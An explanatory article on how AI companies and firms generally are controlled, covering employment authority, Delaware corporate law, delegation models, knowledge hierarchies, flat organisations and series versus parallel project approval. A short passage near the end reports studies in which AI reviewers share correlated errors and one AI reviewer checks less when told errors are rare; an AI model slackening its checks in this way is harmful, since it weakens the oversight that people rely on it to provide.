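# Who controls AI companies: hierarchy, the selection of leaders, and the line between private and public authority

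## What are hierarchy, selection and public authority in a firm?

The best-known companies that build and sell AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ thousands of people, most of whom work under someone else's direction. The question of who controls these companies is partly about contracts, shares, boards and managers, as in any firm. It is also political, because their products affect many people who have no part in running them. Economists, lawyers and philosophers developed the terms for describing corporate control long before AI, with factories and shops in mind, but the same terms fit a laboratory that trains AI models.

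In a hierarchy, some people may direct others and overrule their decisions. Nearly every large firm is a hierarchy. CORE Econ's *The structure of the firm*, a chapter of an economics textbook, reports that the managers of the retailer Walmart direct about 2.1 million employees, more people than served in any army before the nineteenth century. The chapter distinguishes a customer's order, which is a request the seller may turn down, from a manager's order, which is a command. For example, a bakery can tell its staff to show up at eight, but it can only try to attract customers, perhaps with a special offer.

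### The agreement to take direction

Employees are subject to such commands because they have agreed to be. Herbert Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, contrasted a sales contract, which settles in advance what the seller will deliver, with an employment contract, in which the worker takes a wage and lets the boss choose much of the work later. Under Simon's definition, which Aghion and Tirole (1997) quote in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the boss has authority if the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does on the job. In general, the worker permits this only within a given set of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance". A software tester might accept any testing job at any reasonable hour but refuse to clean the director's house.

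Simon used his model to work out when both sides would rationally prefer the open contract, and how far the employer's authority should then extend. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a firm will need either testing or documentation next month, with equal chances. The job it turns out to need is worth 10 to the firm, the other job is worth 2, and either one costs the worker 4 in effort. If the two sides agree on testing today, the firm gets 6 on average, which leaves a gain of 2 for them to share. If the worker agrees to do whichever job the firm picks next month, the firm always gets 10 and the gain is 6. Now suppose the worker hates documentation, so that it costs 14. The firm would still order it half the time, so the worker's average cost would rise to 9 and the gain would shrink to 1. The two sides would do better to agree on testing alone, for a gain of 2, and keep documentation outside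 the area of acceptance.

Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, is less sure that such limits are needed. Raith lets the two sides bargain after the boss gives an order. Under fairly weak conditions, it is then better to include a task in the contract than to exclude it, provided the task is sometimes worth doing. The worker learns from the order how much the firm wants the task done, and the two sides can bargain from there. Another way to keep a disliked task in the contract is to pay extra for it, as with overtime.

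The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation in 1937 for why firms hire employees instead of buying every task separately from independent contractors, and Owens (2026) retells it in *Authority and Agreement*. Contractors would have to renegotiate whenever a machine broke down or a colleague called in sick, and each negotiation takes time and money. A manager with open-ended authority can reassign people without negotiating. Owens argues that a contractor's duties come from a prior agreement, while an employee is subject to this open-ended authority, and that the difference has little to do with how much freedom either has day to day. A factory farmer who sells to a big buyer may work under a contract that fixes almost every detail, but is still a contractor because those duties were agreed in advance. A farm employee with wide discretion is still an employee because the employer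 can withdraw that discretion at any time.

Some economists have doubted that there is any authority in a firm. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a boss who tells an employee to type a letter is like a shopper who tells a grocer which tin of tuna to hand over. Either party can refuse and end their dealings. Raith replies that a contractor who declines a job has broken no agreement, while an employee who disobeys has broken one and stands to lose a job worth keeping. In Raith's model, dismissal is the employer's only sanction, so the wage has to be high enough that the worker minds losing it. Owens adds milder sanctions such as bad shifts, pay cuts and demotion, but also thinks that most firms depend on employees feeling obliged to obey, since constant checking would cost too much. Owens's point seems stronger for work that is hard to monitor, because the threat of dismissal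 does little about disobedience that nobody notices.

On Owens's account, an employee's obligation to obey has limits. An order to drive the company van at twice the speed limit does not bind the driver, and neither does an order about whom to marry, but an order that is merely foolish does. Owens also holds that the employer is responsible for binding orders, so an employee who carries out a misguided one can refer complaints to the employer. The employee must still judge whether an order is binding, and is to blame if that judgment is wrong.

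### From shareholders to technical staff

The person who gives an employee orders usually takes orders too. In a company, the chain of authority runs from shareholders to directors, then to the chief executive, the managers and the technical staff. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual reference for the top of the chain. Other states have similar rules.

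Shareholders own the company's shares, which carry votes, but they do not run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, and Open Casebook, a free law textbook, stresses that shareholders have no right to manage daily operations. Aghion and Tirole list what is left to them: electing directors, deciding on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter (the founding document that a company files with the state), and deciding matters in which directors have conflicts of interest. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors, normally without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

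CORE Econ describes the owners as deciding long-term strategy "through their board of directors". This is acceptable shorthand, but shareholders ordinarily cannot order the directors to adopt a different strategy. They have to replace the directors or threaten to do so.

Directors act as a group, by majority vote. Each must be a human being but need not own shares. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Roughly, directors must put the company's interests ahead of their own and inform themselves before they decide. They may rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, so a board can lawfully approve technical work that none of its members could check in detail.

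The chief executive's powers come from the board and the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. Section 142 of the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles, duties and terms to the bylaws or the board. It does not mention a chief executive, and the only duties it specifies for officers are signing documents and keeping the minutes. The board therefore delegates most of the chief executive's authority, and can usually take it back.

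Further down the hierarchy, corporate law has few rules about who decides what. A head of research can assign projects, and an engineer can choose how to write a piece of code, because someone above them delegated those choices. Technical staff seldom have a legal right to make the final decision, but their superiors often follow their advice because the staff know more. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

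Much of this is only the default. A charter can transfer the board's powers to other people, let one class of shareholders elect particular directors, or give one director more votes than another, so two companies under the same statute can have very different people in charge.

### Deciding, picking and answering

Three questions about any post are easily confused: who makes the decisions, who picks that person, and to whom that person must answer. Here, answering to someone means having to give them reasons when they ask and being liable to some consequence if the reasons are bad.

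In a hypothetical company that makes insulin pumps, the chief engineer decides which designs go on sale. The retired founder appoints the chief engineer but cannot dismiss one. Only a panel of patients can do that, and it can also call the engineer in and ask for an explanation. An outsider who knew only that the founder had chosen the engineer would wrongly guess that the engineer answers to the founder rather than to the patients.

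Real companies show milder versions. A Delaware charter may let one class of shareholders elect a director, but that director owes loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, not only to that class. Owens discusses a firm owned by its employees. At the annual meeting they appoint the managers, can dismiss them and set the general direction of policy. Between meetings they have to follow the managers' instructions, because letting each employee ignore any instruction that seemed mistaken would likely cause chaos.

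### Ways of filling a post

A selection mechanism is the rule that puts people into positions and takes them out again. Five of them cover most cases.

- Appointment: a superior names someone, as a restaurant owner names the head chef.
- Election: a group votes, as pupils do for a class representative.
- Co-option: the members of a body choose their own successors, as the trustees of a small charity often do when one of them retires.
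- Competition: candidates go through a common test and the best result wins, as in an orchestra's blind audition.
- Lot: chance decides, as when a court draws names for a jury.

Companies mix these. Shareholders elect the board, and the board usually appoints the chief executive. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a company to hold an annual meeting to elect directors unless shareholders elect them by written consent. If the company doesn't hold the meeting, any shareholder can eventually ask a court to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter sets a different number, as it does in companies with multi-class shares. Unless the company has adopted another rule, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so if only five candidates run for five seats, each needs just one vote.

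How votes are counted can matter as much as the right to vote. Suppose one shareholder holds 60 of a company's 100 shares, another holds 40, and five board seats are up for election. Under ordinary voting, the first shareholder wins every seat by 60 votes to 40. Delaware also allows a company to adopt cumulative voting, in which each shareholder's votes equal their shares multiplied by the number of seats, and can be concentrated on a few candidates. The smaller shareholder then has 200 votes and can give 100 to each of two candidates. The larger shareholder has 300, too few to give four candidates more than 100 each, so the smaller shareholder is sure of two seats.

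When a director resigns or the board adds a seat, the remaining directors may, unless the charter or bylaws forbid it, choose the new director themselves, a practice called co-option. Even a sole remaining director may do this. The new director normally stands for election by the shareholders later, but as an incumbent.

### Leaving and objecting

People who dislike what an organisation is doing can respond in two basic ways, which Hirschman (1970) called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, as when a member quits or a customer switches to a competing product. Voice means staying and pressing for change. A shareholder can sell the shares or vote against the directors, and an employee can resign or argue with the manager. Hirschman was writing about organisations in decline, and questioned whether competition, which relies wholly on exit, works well in certain important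 situations.

If Raith is right that employers have to pay a premium to secure obedience, that premium also makes exit costly, because a worker who resigns gives up a job that pays better than the alternatives. Exit has no clear meaning for people outside the firm. Someone who lives downwind of a factory may have no job there to resign from, no purchases to stop and no vote at its annual meeting, and usually has to turn to a court or a government.

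### How a government's authority differs

Public authority is power that officials exercise in the name of a political community, backed by law. It differs from an employer's authority in where it comes from, what it covers, who votes and how people leave. An employer's authority comes from ownership of the firm and from a contract that each employee has signed, whereas a state claims to bind people who have signed nothing. Owens reports a familiar doubt that any form of consent could both justify that claim and plausibly describe most of a population. An employer can command only its own staff on matters of work, and its last resort is to dismiss them. A law can cover everyone in a territory, and the state keeps physical force almost entirely to itself, so an employer who wants to enforce a contract by force has to apply to the state. Votes in a company normally go with shares, so a large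 shareholder has many and an employee without shares has none, while in a democracy each adult citizen has one. An employee can resign, perhaps after a notice period, and look for another employer or try self-employment, an option that Owens thinks has no clear counterpart in politics. Most citizens are born under their government and can leave it only by moving to another country, which will have a government of its own.

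## How can managers control technical work they understand less well than their staff?

A head of research may have the formal authority to cancel any project in her department, but if only the engineers can tell which projects are promising, they have most of the real authority. This can happen at several levels of a company. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over a board that top executives may dominate, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

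A manager can learn enough to judge the work herself, but this takes time and can discourage her staff from finding things out.

### Why closer checking can reduce initiative

Aghion and Tirole built a model of this problem. Suppose the head of research and an engineer have to choose the next project from at least three that look alike at first. One would be best for the head of research, and one, possibly the same, would be best for the engineer, perhaps because it would help his career. At least one would be bad enough that neither would want to choose blindly. Both investigate. She has probability E of learning how all the projects would turn out, and he has probability e. Each can raise their own probability with more effort.

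If the manager is informed, she picks her own favourite option, whatever her staff member recommends. If only he is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because it will probably benefit her somewhat and choosing without information might be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

Suppose, for illustration, that his favourite project is worth 1 to him and that effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2, so each small increase in e reduces it by e times that increase. What he learns affects the decision only if she is uninformed, which has probability 1 − E. He therefore raises e until it equals 1 − E. He investigates less when she investigates more, because his findings are then less likely to affect the decision.

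Her own favourite is worth 1 to her, his is worth 0.6 to her on average, and her effort costs E²/2. Her net payoff is

E + 0.6(1 − E)e − E²/2.

The first term covers cases where she is informed, and the second covers cases where she approves his recommendation. Substituting e = 1 − E gives the following results.

| Chance that she is informed (E) | Chance that he is informed (e) | Her net payoff |
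| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If she cuts E from 0.5 to 0.2, she gets her own favourite less often. But her effort cost falls from 0.125 to 0.02, and the average value to her of his recommendations rises from 0.15 to 0.384, so she gains overall. With these numbers, she would do best by committing not to investigate at all.

Her promise works only if he believes it. Suppose she promises E = 0.2 and he responds with e = 0.8. She then does best to break the promise and raise E to 0.52. If he expects that, he cuts e to 0.48, which makes her want to raise E to about 0.71, and so on until she does all the investigating and he does none. She ends up with 0.5, the worst result in the table.

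She could avoid this by giving him the formal right to choose. He would then investigate fully, she would stop investigating, and she would get 0.6. But this works only if their interests are close enough. If his favourite project were worth 0.3 to her, she would get 0.3 by delegating and 0.5 by doing everything herself.

All of this concerns the search for good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this search with monitoring for acts everyone already knows to be wrong, such as embezzlement, where closer checking improves behaviour. A research manager usually has to do both, so she might reasonably audit expenses and safety procedures in detail while leaving the choice of experiments to her staff.

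A manager's power to overrule an engineer can also make him keep quiet. Suppose her favourite project is worth 0.4 to him on average, and he has a 0.8 chance of being informed. If he tells her something that makes her own investigation easier, she is more likely to choose for herself, which gives him 0.4. If she stays uninformed, he can expect 0.8, so he has a reason to say nothing. If he had the final say, he could share what he knew without that worry. In the model, this result can reverse when their interests are close and communication takes effort, so that he tells her more when she has the final say.

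### Making it believable that the boss will stay out

Being very busy is another way for managers who keep the final say to convince staff that they will not interfere too much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm gains by giving each superior so many subordinates that the last one would be a net loss if everyone's effort stayed the same, because effort rises when she has less time to check each person. A promise to spend her time playing golf would have the same effect if staff believed it, but Aghion and Tirole point out that they would not.

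A manager who deals with many subordinates over the years can also build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. Deadlines also make her less likely to overrule them. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week spent checking a proposal loses sales, so she is more likely to approve it after a quick look. An engineer whose project she would dislike might therefore be tempted to submit it late, although the lateness could make her suspicious.

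Another arrangement lets staff start work without permission while their superior keeps the power to stop it later. Stopping a project already under way is disruptive, so she will do it only if continuing looks much worse. Staff have more freedom than if they needed approval in advance, but less than if nobody could stop them. When they have several superiors, their freedom depends heavily on how the superiors' interests differ, whether each has a veto and in what order they approve. A clever subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other.

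Companies seem to divide decisions roughly in line with the theory. According to Aghion and Tirole, headquarters have traditionally kept control of long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, where one division's preferred choice could hurt the rest of the firm. Divisions have often been free to decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment. This evidence is suggestive at best. Real authority is hard to measure, since counting how often bosses overrule their staff misses the proposals that staff never made because they expected a refusal.

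### Passing up only the hard problems

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) starts from a shortage of time rather than a conflict of interest. It would be wasteful for everyone in a firm to learn to solve rare problems, so junior staff learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a superior who has learned to solve rarer ones. On a software company's support desk, for example, front-line staff reset passwords but pass on a corrupted database.

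How many people can one superior support in this way? Suppose each worker meets one problem a day. Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and h the part of a day that the superior needs for each question that reaches her. With n workers, she gets n(1 − F) questions a day, which take her hn(1 − F) days to deal with. She has only one day, so hn(1 − F) = 1, and therefore

n = 1/(h(1 − F)).

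A manager's span of control is the number of people she can support. If each question takes her half a day and workers solve 80% of their problems themselves, she can support 10 people. If they solve 90%, she can support 20, because each brings her half as many questions. In new research the share may be much lower. If workers solve only half their problems, she can support four people.

The best economic evidence cited here for knowledge hierarchies comes from law firms. Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* uses data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30%. That estimate depends on their model of how law firms work, because no one has tested the effect by reorganising firms at random. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* covers thousands of law offices in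 the 1992 Census of Services, and those data also fit a central proposition of this kind of model.

Passing hard problems up to a superior may work unusually well in law, because a senior partner has often seen more cases than a junior lawyer. A research director may know less about a new technique than the person asking for help with it. The director may still have a better view of the company's priorities, but that will not help to fix a failed experiment. The approach also relies on staff to recognise what they cannot solve. An engineer who wrongly thinks a repair has worked will not pass the problem up, so the superior may never hear of it.

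### Rules, results, norms and budgets

A manager who cannot judge the work directly can try to control something easier to observe. The management scholar William Ouchi argued in 1979 that the right choice of what to control depends on whether managers know which steps lead to a good result and whether they can measure that result. In a tin-can factory, they know the steps and can check that workers follow them. In a fashion boutique, they may not know exactly what makes a good buyer, but they can count sales. Neither approach works in Ouchi's third example, a research laboratory, which has to rely largely on shared values.

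Henry Mintzberg, another management scholar, made a related list in the same year. Managers can standardise the steps of the work, its output or the skills of the people who do it. Otherwise they have to supervise directly or let colleagues coordinate by talking to each other. Standard skills can replace many instructions. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who have barely met can operate together because each knows from training what the other will do.

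**Rules** suit the parts of research that repeat, such as storing dangerous chemicals or recording results. They help much less when nobody knows the right next step. Experts may also evade rules they consider bad. Schou and Nesheim (2024), in *What we do in the shadows*, interviewed staff at a large energy company that had centralised control over tasks and introduced digital systems to reduce its engineers' autonomy. The engineers regained some control through what Schou and Nesheim call "stealth work". They complied strategically while working around the system, drew on experts' traditional control in the company, and concealed how much of it they still had. They also used small hacks that made the digital controls less useful.

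Interviews at one company cannot show how common this is, or whether the engineers' way of working was better. But *Checkmate* reports similar behaviour at a psychiatric centre, based on fieldwork and 41 interviews. Standard care pathways and electronic records left staff there little room for professional judgement. Open criticism mostly had no effect, so some staff used secret workarounds. The workarounds made extra work for them and left them feeling inadequate and afraid of getting caught. Hirschman's exit and voice do not quite cover such cases, since the staff neither leave nor object openly. A manager who hears no complaints may wrongly conclude that everyone is following the rules.

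A manager who can **measure output** can pay for results without supervising each step. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a bonus gives the subordinate more real authority because he works harder to find a good project, and his superior, who keeps less of the profit, gains less from checking. They cite the historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. Its head office ran the long-established businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were newer and good bonuses were harder to design.

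The difficulty is greater in research, where a valuable result may take years to appear, several teams may have contributed to it, and a sensible experiment can fail through bad luck. If a manager rewards something quicker to count, such as the number of papers, staff have a reason to split one good paper into three.

**Shared norms and training** can influence work that nobody is watching. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment and training as ways to bring a subordinate's interests closer to the superior's, which would raise the 0.6 in the example above. But experts also bring professional norms, which can conflict with the firm's aims. A scientist trained to publish may resent an employer who wants secrecy. Norms are also hard to pass on when a firm hires very quickly, and they offer little protection against a mistake that the whole profession shares.

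**Budgets and equipment** give a manager some control even if she cannot follow the experiments. An observatory can ration telescope time, and an AI lab can ration computing power. But the manager still has to rank the projects, usually by relying on proposals from the experts who want the money. Budgets also do little to control cheap work. If a committee refuses to fund an unusual idea, it may never find out that the idea was good.

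### Does it help if the boss knows the job?

A manager with technical expertise can check work with less effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she therefore makes fewer bad decisions but is also more tempted to interfere. The model leaves out other things an expert boss might do, such as giving useful advice or matching people to suitable tasks.

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) examines job satisfaction in a British survey of about 1,600 people in 2000. Workers rated how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if the worker was away. After adjustment for pay and other factors, those who answered "very true" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point satisfaction scale than those who answered "not true at all". This difference was almost double the combined effect of being married and working in the public sector.

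Workers in a larger American sample, of about 27,000, rated their supervisor's competence. Those with the highest-rated supervisors scored nearly a point higher on a four-point job satisfaction scale than those with the lowest-rated. Cheerful people may like both their jobs and their bosses, which could explain part of the gap, so Artz and colleagues followed the same workers over time. Among people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace, each one-step rise in the supervisor's rating went with a rise of 0.121 points in satisfaction, or about 0.36 across the whole range.

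That is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that competent supervisors make working life better. Nobody assigned the supervisors at random, and a worker's mood can change even if the job does not. Artz and colleagues reply that mood is a poor explanation for some of their other results. In a sample of about 6,000 young Americans, for instance, workers were slightly more satisfied if their supervisor had risen through the company or had started or owned it, and whether a supervisor had done so is a fairly factual question. Workers with competent supervisors were also more likely to say they had the chance to do what they did best.

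None of these surveys measured whether the bosses made better technical decisions. But job satisfaction predicts whether people quit, so it matters to a firm that would struggle to replace its specialists. Such a firm might therefore promote some of them into management, though someone who can do the work may not be able to run a team.

### The case for flat organisation, and the reply

Supporters of flat organisation want few or no layers of management. They argue that experts will have more ideas, and act on them faster, if they do not need permission from someone who understands the work less well. Their favourite example is the game company Valve, which in 2012 had more than a hundred employees and no managers. Employees chose their projects, could switch at any time and could start new ones. The company was growing quickly.

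Other experiments went worse. Fast Company Middle East's *Why it’s dangerous to have a company without hierarchy*, an excerpt from a book by two people involved in Google's programme for start-ups, describes how Google's founders removed its engineering managers in the company's early days. A few hundred people then reported to a single vice-president. Staff took expense reports and minor personal conflicts straight to the founders, some projects duplicated each other, and others lacked the resources they needed. The experiment lasted only a few months.

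Garicano's formula suggests why. If each question took half a day, one manager could support 300 engineers only if they solved more than 99% of their problems without help. Some overload may encourage initiative, but this was probably far too much. The engineers also wanted feedback and career advice, which someone managing hundreds of people could hardly give them.

The online shoe retailer Zappos had similar trouble after it adopted "holacracy" in 2014, which let employees form their own working groups with full power to make decisions. Two years later, the founder told everyone to commit to the system or take a severance package, and a third of the 1,500 employees left. Within three years of adopting holacracy, Zappos was bringing some hierarchy back. Its self-managed teams had spent a lot of time negotiating with each other, and Coase thought firms existed to avoid such negotiation.

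Stories like these are easy to pick selectively, so a large sample is useful. *The myth of the flat start‐up* (Lee, 2022) compared video game start-ups and found that flatter firms did better creatively, while firms with more levels of management did better commercially. Fast Company Middle East reports that, across studios responsible for more than 190,000 games, each extra layer of management was associated with customer ratings about 1% lower and global sales about 14% higher.

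Lee's explanation is that managers in flat firms have too much directing to do, while their subordinates drift into power struggles and aimless exploration. That is plausible, but studios that already sell well can also afford more managers, so adding a layer of management to a struggling studio may not raise its sales by anything like 14%. A game studio may reasonably accept a small loss of originality for higher sales, but the same tradeoff may be a bad one for a research laboratory whose main purpose is original work.

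Managers also may not always reduce originality. *Organizational design choices of high-tech startups* (2019) found that, among 2,431 German firms, those with middle managers were significantly more innovative than those without. Middle managers may free up time for founders, who make most of the important decisions in a start-up and can easily have too much to do. The study allows that middle managers might hinder innovation in large firms. Lee said in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Startups Need Hierarchical Structure* that start-ups that succeed after beginning flat usually add managers at about 20 or 30 employees.

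Removing official bosses does not necessarily make people equal, either. In the same interview, Lee said that when nobody is formally in charge, men, who are usually the majority in start-ups, tend to gain influence and take the most promising projects. Job seekers may expect this. In a field experiment with 8,000 candidates, Lee and co-authors found that advertising a flat structure reduced women's share of applicants by 25%.

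## How does the order of approvals change which projects go ahead?

Each layer of management adds someone who can turn a proposal down. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how two ways of combining several people's judgments affect which projects go ahead. It assumes that everyone rejects some good projects and accepts some bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

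"Hierarchy" here has a narrower meaning than usual, concerning whose approval a project needs rather than who gives orders. Three equal partners who must all agree on an investment would count. Sah and Stiglitz also borrow less confusing terms from electrical circuits. Screeners are in series if all of them must approve a project, and in parallel if approval from any one of them is enough.

### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

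Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If a second, equally able reviewer must also approve, 64% of good projects (80% of 80%) and 9% of bad ones (30% of 30%) go ahead. If either reviewer can approve a project alone, it is blocked only when both reject it. Both reject 4% of good projects (20% of 20%) and 49% of bad ones (70% of 70%), so 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead.

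This comparison in money assumes that half the proposals are good, each good project that goes ahead gains 1, and a rejected proposal earns nothing. If a bad project that goes ahead loses 1, the average gain per proposal with a single reviewer is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. This table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Arrangement | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Average if a bad one loses 1 | Average if a bad one loses 10 |
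| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% | 0.275 | −0.13 |
| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% | 0.225 | −2.07 |
| Three in series | 51% | 3% | 0.243 | +0.12 |

The arrangement makes little difference when a bad project loses only as much as a good one gains, but it matters a great deal when a bad project loses ten times as much. In that case, using two reviewers in series is slightly worse than rejecting every project, which would earn zero. Three reviewers produce a small profit, although they reject almost half the good projects. A fourth would raise the average profit to 0.16, and a fifth would lower it.

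The two-person arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree. In the example, 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones get a split verdict, so if good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the firm should reject projects that split the reviewers. Stricter reviewers, who passed 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, would split over 48% of the good and 32% of the bad, which makes parallel approval better. Sah and Stiglitz's general rule is that, with equal numbers and stakes, parallel approval is better if a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. With the original reviewers and equal stakes, parallel approval becomes better when more than about 57% of proposals are good.

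Swapping the order of two reviewers in series doesn't change these results, but it does change each reviewer's workload. Out of 200 proposals, half of them good, the first reviewer sees all 200 and the second sees only 110. A firm might therefore start with a quick, cheap check and save its best experts for the proposals that pass. However, a crude first check may reject good projects, which the experts would then never see.

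### When a second reviewer adds little

These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, that their pass rates don't change with the arrangement, and that reviews cost nothing. In real organisations, all three assumptions are often false.

Two reviewers who trained in the same place and read the same slides will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time the second reviewer in series repeats the first one's verdict. The pair then passes 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%, and when a bad project loses 10, the average falls from −0.13 to about −0.6. If the second reviewer always repeats the first, the results are the same as with one reviewer.

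Researchers have measured this problem in AI models, which some organisations now use as reviewers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested 28 models on approving or rejecting factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation between errors was about 0.6, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical mistakes. Asking the same model again usually added almost nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on short reading problems. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of human readers 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have done so 99.99% of the time. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so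 the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

Reviewers can also depend on the person whose project they are judging. If they rely on an engineer's summary that leaves out a failed test, adding reviewers will not bring the test to light. Reviewers may also worry about their careers, since the boss who wants a project approved may have a say in who gets promoted. Sah and Stiglitz note that promotion is often an important reward in hierarchical organisations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA deals with both kinds of dependence by having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could kill astronauts.

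Each reviewer may also rely on the other to catch mistakes. If each then passes 55% of bad projects instead of 30%, two reviewers in series pass about 30%, no better than one careful reviewer, and the firm still loses 36% of its good projects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked financial figures drafted by another AI. Nine lookups were enough to check everything. When told that only 3% of the figures were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average.

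People do not always slacken in this way. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research which found that inspectors worked no less hard with a moderately reliable partner, and sometimes worked harder with a poor one. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, people are more likely to slacken when nobody can trace the result to a particular team member. Recording who checked what may therefore help.

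Even diligent reviewers may change their standards to suit the arrangement. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers in their model choose how strict to be, those in parallel were stricter, because nobody would recheck what they approved and another reviewer had already rejected some of the projects they saw. Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, likewise report that an organisation's structure affects both how its members vote and how their votes are combined, and that these two effects work against each other. Such adjustments can reverse which arrangement earns more. When standards are fixed, a poor mix of proposals favours series approval, but in one example that Sah and Stiglitz worked out with adjustable standards, parallel approval earned more when fewer than half the proposals were good.

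Finally, reviews take time. If waiting for a second review cuts the value of a good project by 10% and a bad project loses 1, two reviewers in series earn 0.243, slightly less than the 0.25 from one reviewer. If a bad project loses 10, the second review is still well worth the delay. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the model to find the best number of reviewers when evaluation has a cost.

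At Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, new product proposals often went through more than 40 reviews in series before reaching the chief executive. If each reviewer had independently passed 80% of good proposals, only about one good proposal in 7,500 would have survived, so the reviewers must have been far more lenient or asked for changes instead of refusing. Long chains also discourage people from proposing projects. In the two-reviewer example, a good project has a 96% chance of approval in parallel and a 64% chance in series, so a firm that uses series approval would need to offer a reward 1.5 times as large for an accepted project to give inventors the same expected return.

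### A test on mutual funds

The Procter & Gamble case comes from *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012), the first large test of the model. Most firms keep no usable record of the projects they turned down, which makes wrongly rejected projects hard to count. But mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets, have to publish their holdings, so Csaszar could see which shares each fund bought and make a reasonable list of those it passed over.

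The study covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy, over ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar sorted the funds using descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. In 233 centralised funds, several managers had to agree on each purchase. In 52 decentralised funds, each manager could buy alone. The other 324 had a single manager. Buying a share that then did worse than the average on the fund's list counted as an error of commission, and passing over one that matched or beat that average counted as an error of omission. Csaszar scored each fund against 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, so that a fund would not appear more error-prone just because it bought more shares.

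The results matched the model's predictions. Decentralised funds bought 30–50% more shares than centralised ones, missed fewer good ones and picked more bad ones. Single-manager funds fell in between, but did not differ significantly from centralised funds. Csaszar calculates that a similar cut in one kind of error alone would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But the differences in the two kinds of error almost exactly cancelled out, so total error was about the same for all three structures.

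The funds were not assigned these structures at random. Where Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree. Decentralised funds may also have bought more partly because they split their money among managers who each filled their own portfolio. However, structure had no significant effect on errors in selling, which fund managers described as a largely automatic process. This is what one would expect if the effect came from how managers approve purchases, and it makes a general difference in skill or style a less likely explanation.

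For a fund, missing a gain of one dollar is as bad as losing a dollar, so neither structure has a clear advantage. Csaszar suggests that organisations should require more agreement if bad projects would hurt them more than missed opportunities, and less if the reverse is true, as it may be for a well-funded research laboratory racing to be first.

### Letting one person stop everything

In some organisations, a project goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this rule selects the same projects as one that requires everyone's approval. But a veto works only if the others hear of it in time.

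The poll before a rocket launch is a well-known example. The launch director asks each station in turn whether it is "go", and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, nobody has to win the argument. Newsday reported that the poll for NASA's Artemis II mission in 2026 took place during a planned 30-minute pause in the countdown, which NASA could extend if the team found a problem. With so many people able to say no, there will be false alarms. If each of ten stations had a 2% chance of objecting wrongly, they would delay about 18% of launches unnecessarily. These delays are usually worth accepting because the rocket can still fly later, while launching with a real fault could destroy it.

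A veto does more harm when it kills a project outright. When IBM mainly sold mainframe computers, its "nonconcur" policy let any department veto a project started anywhere in the firm. A project that affected many departments therefore needed the consent of all of them, including some with little to gain from it.

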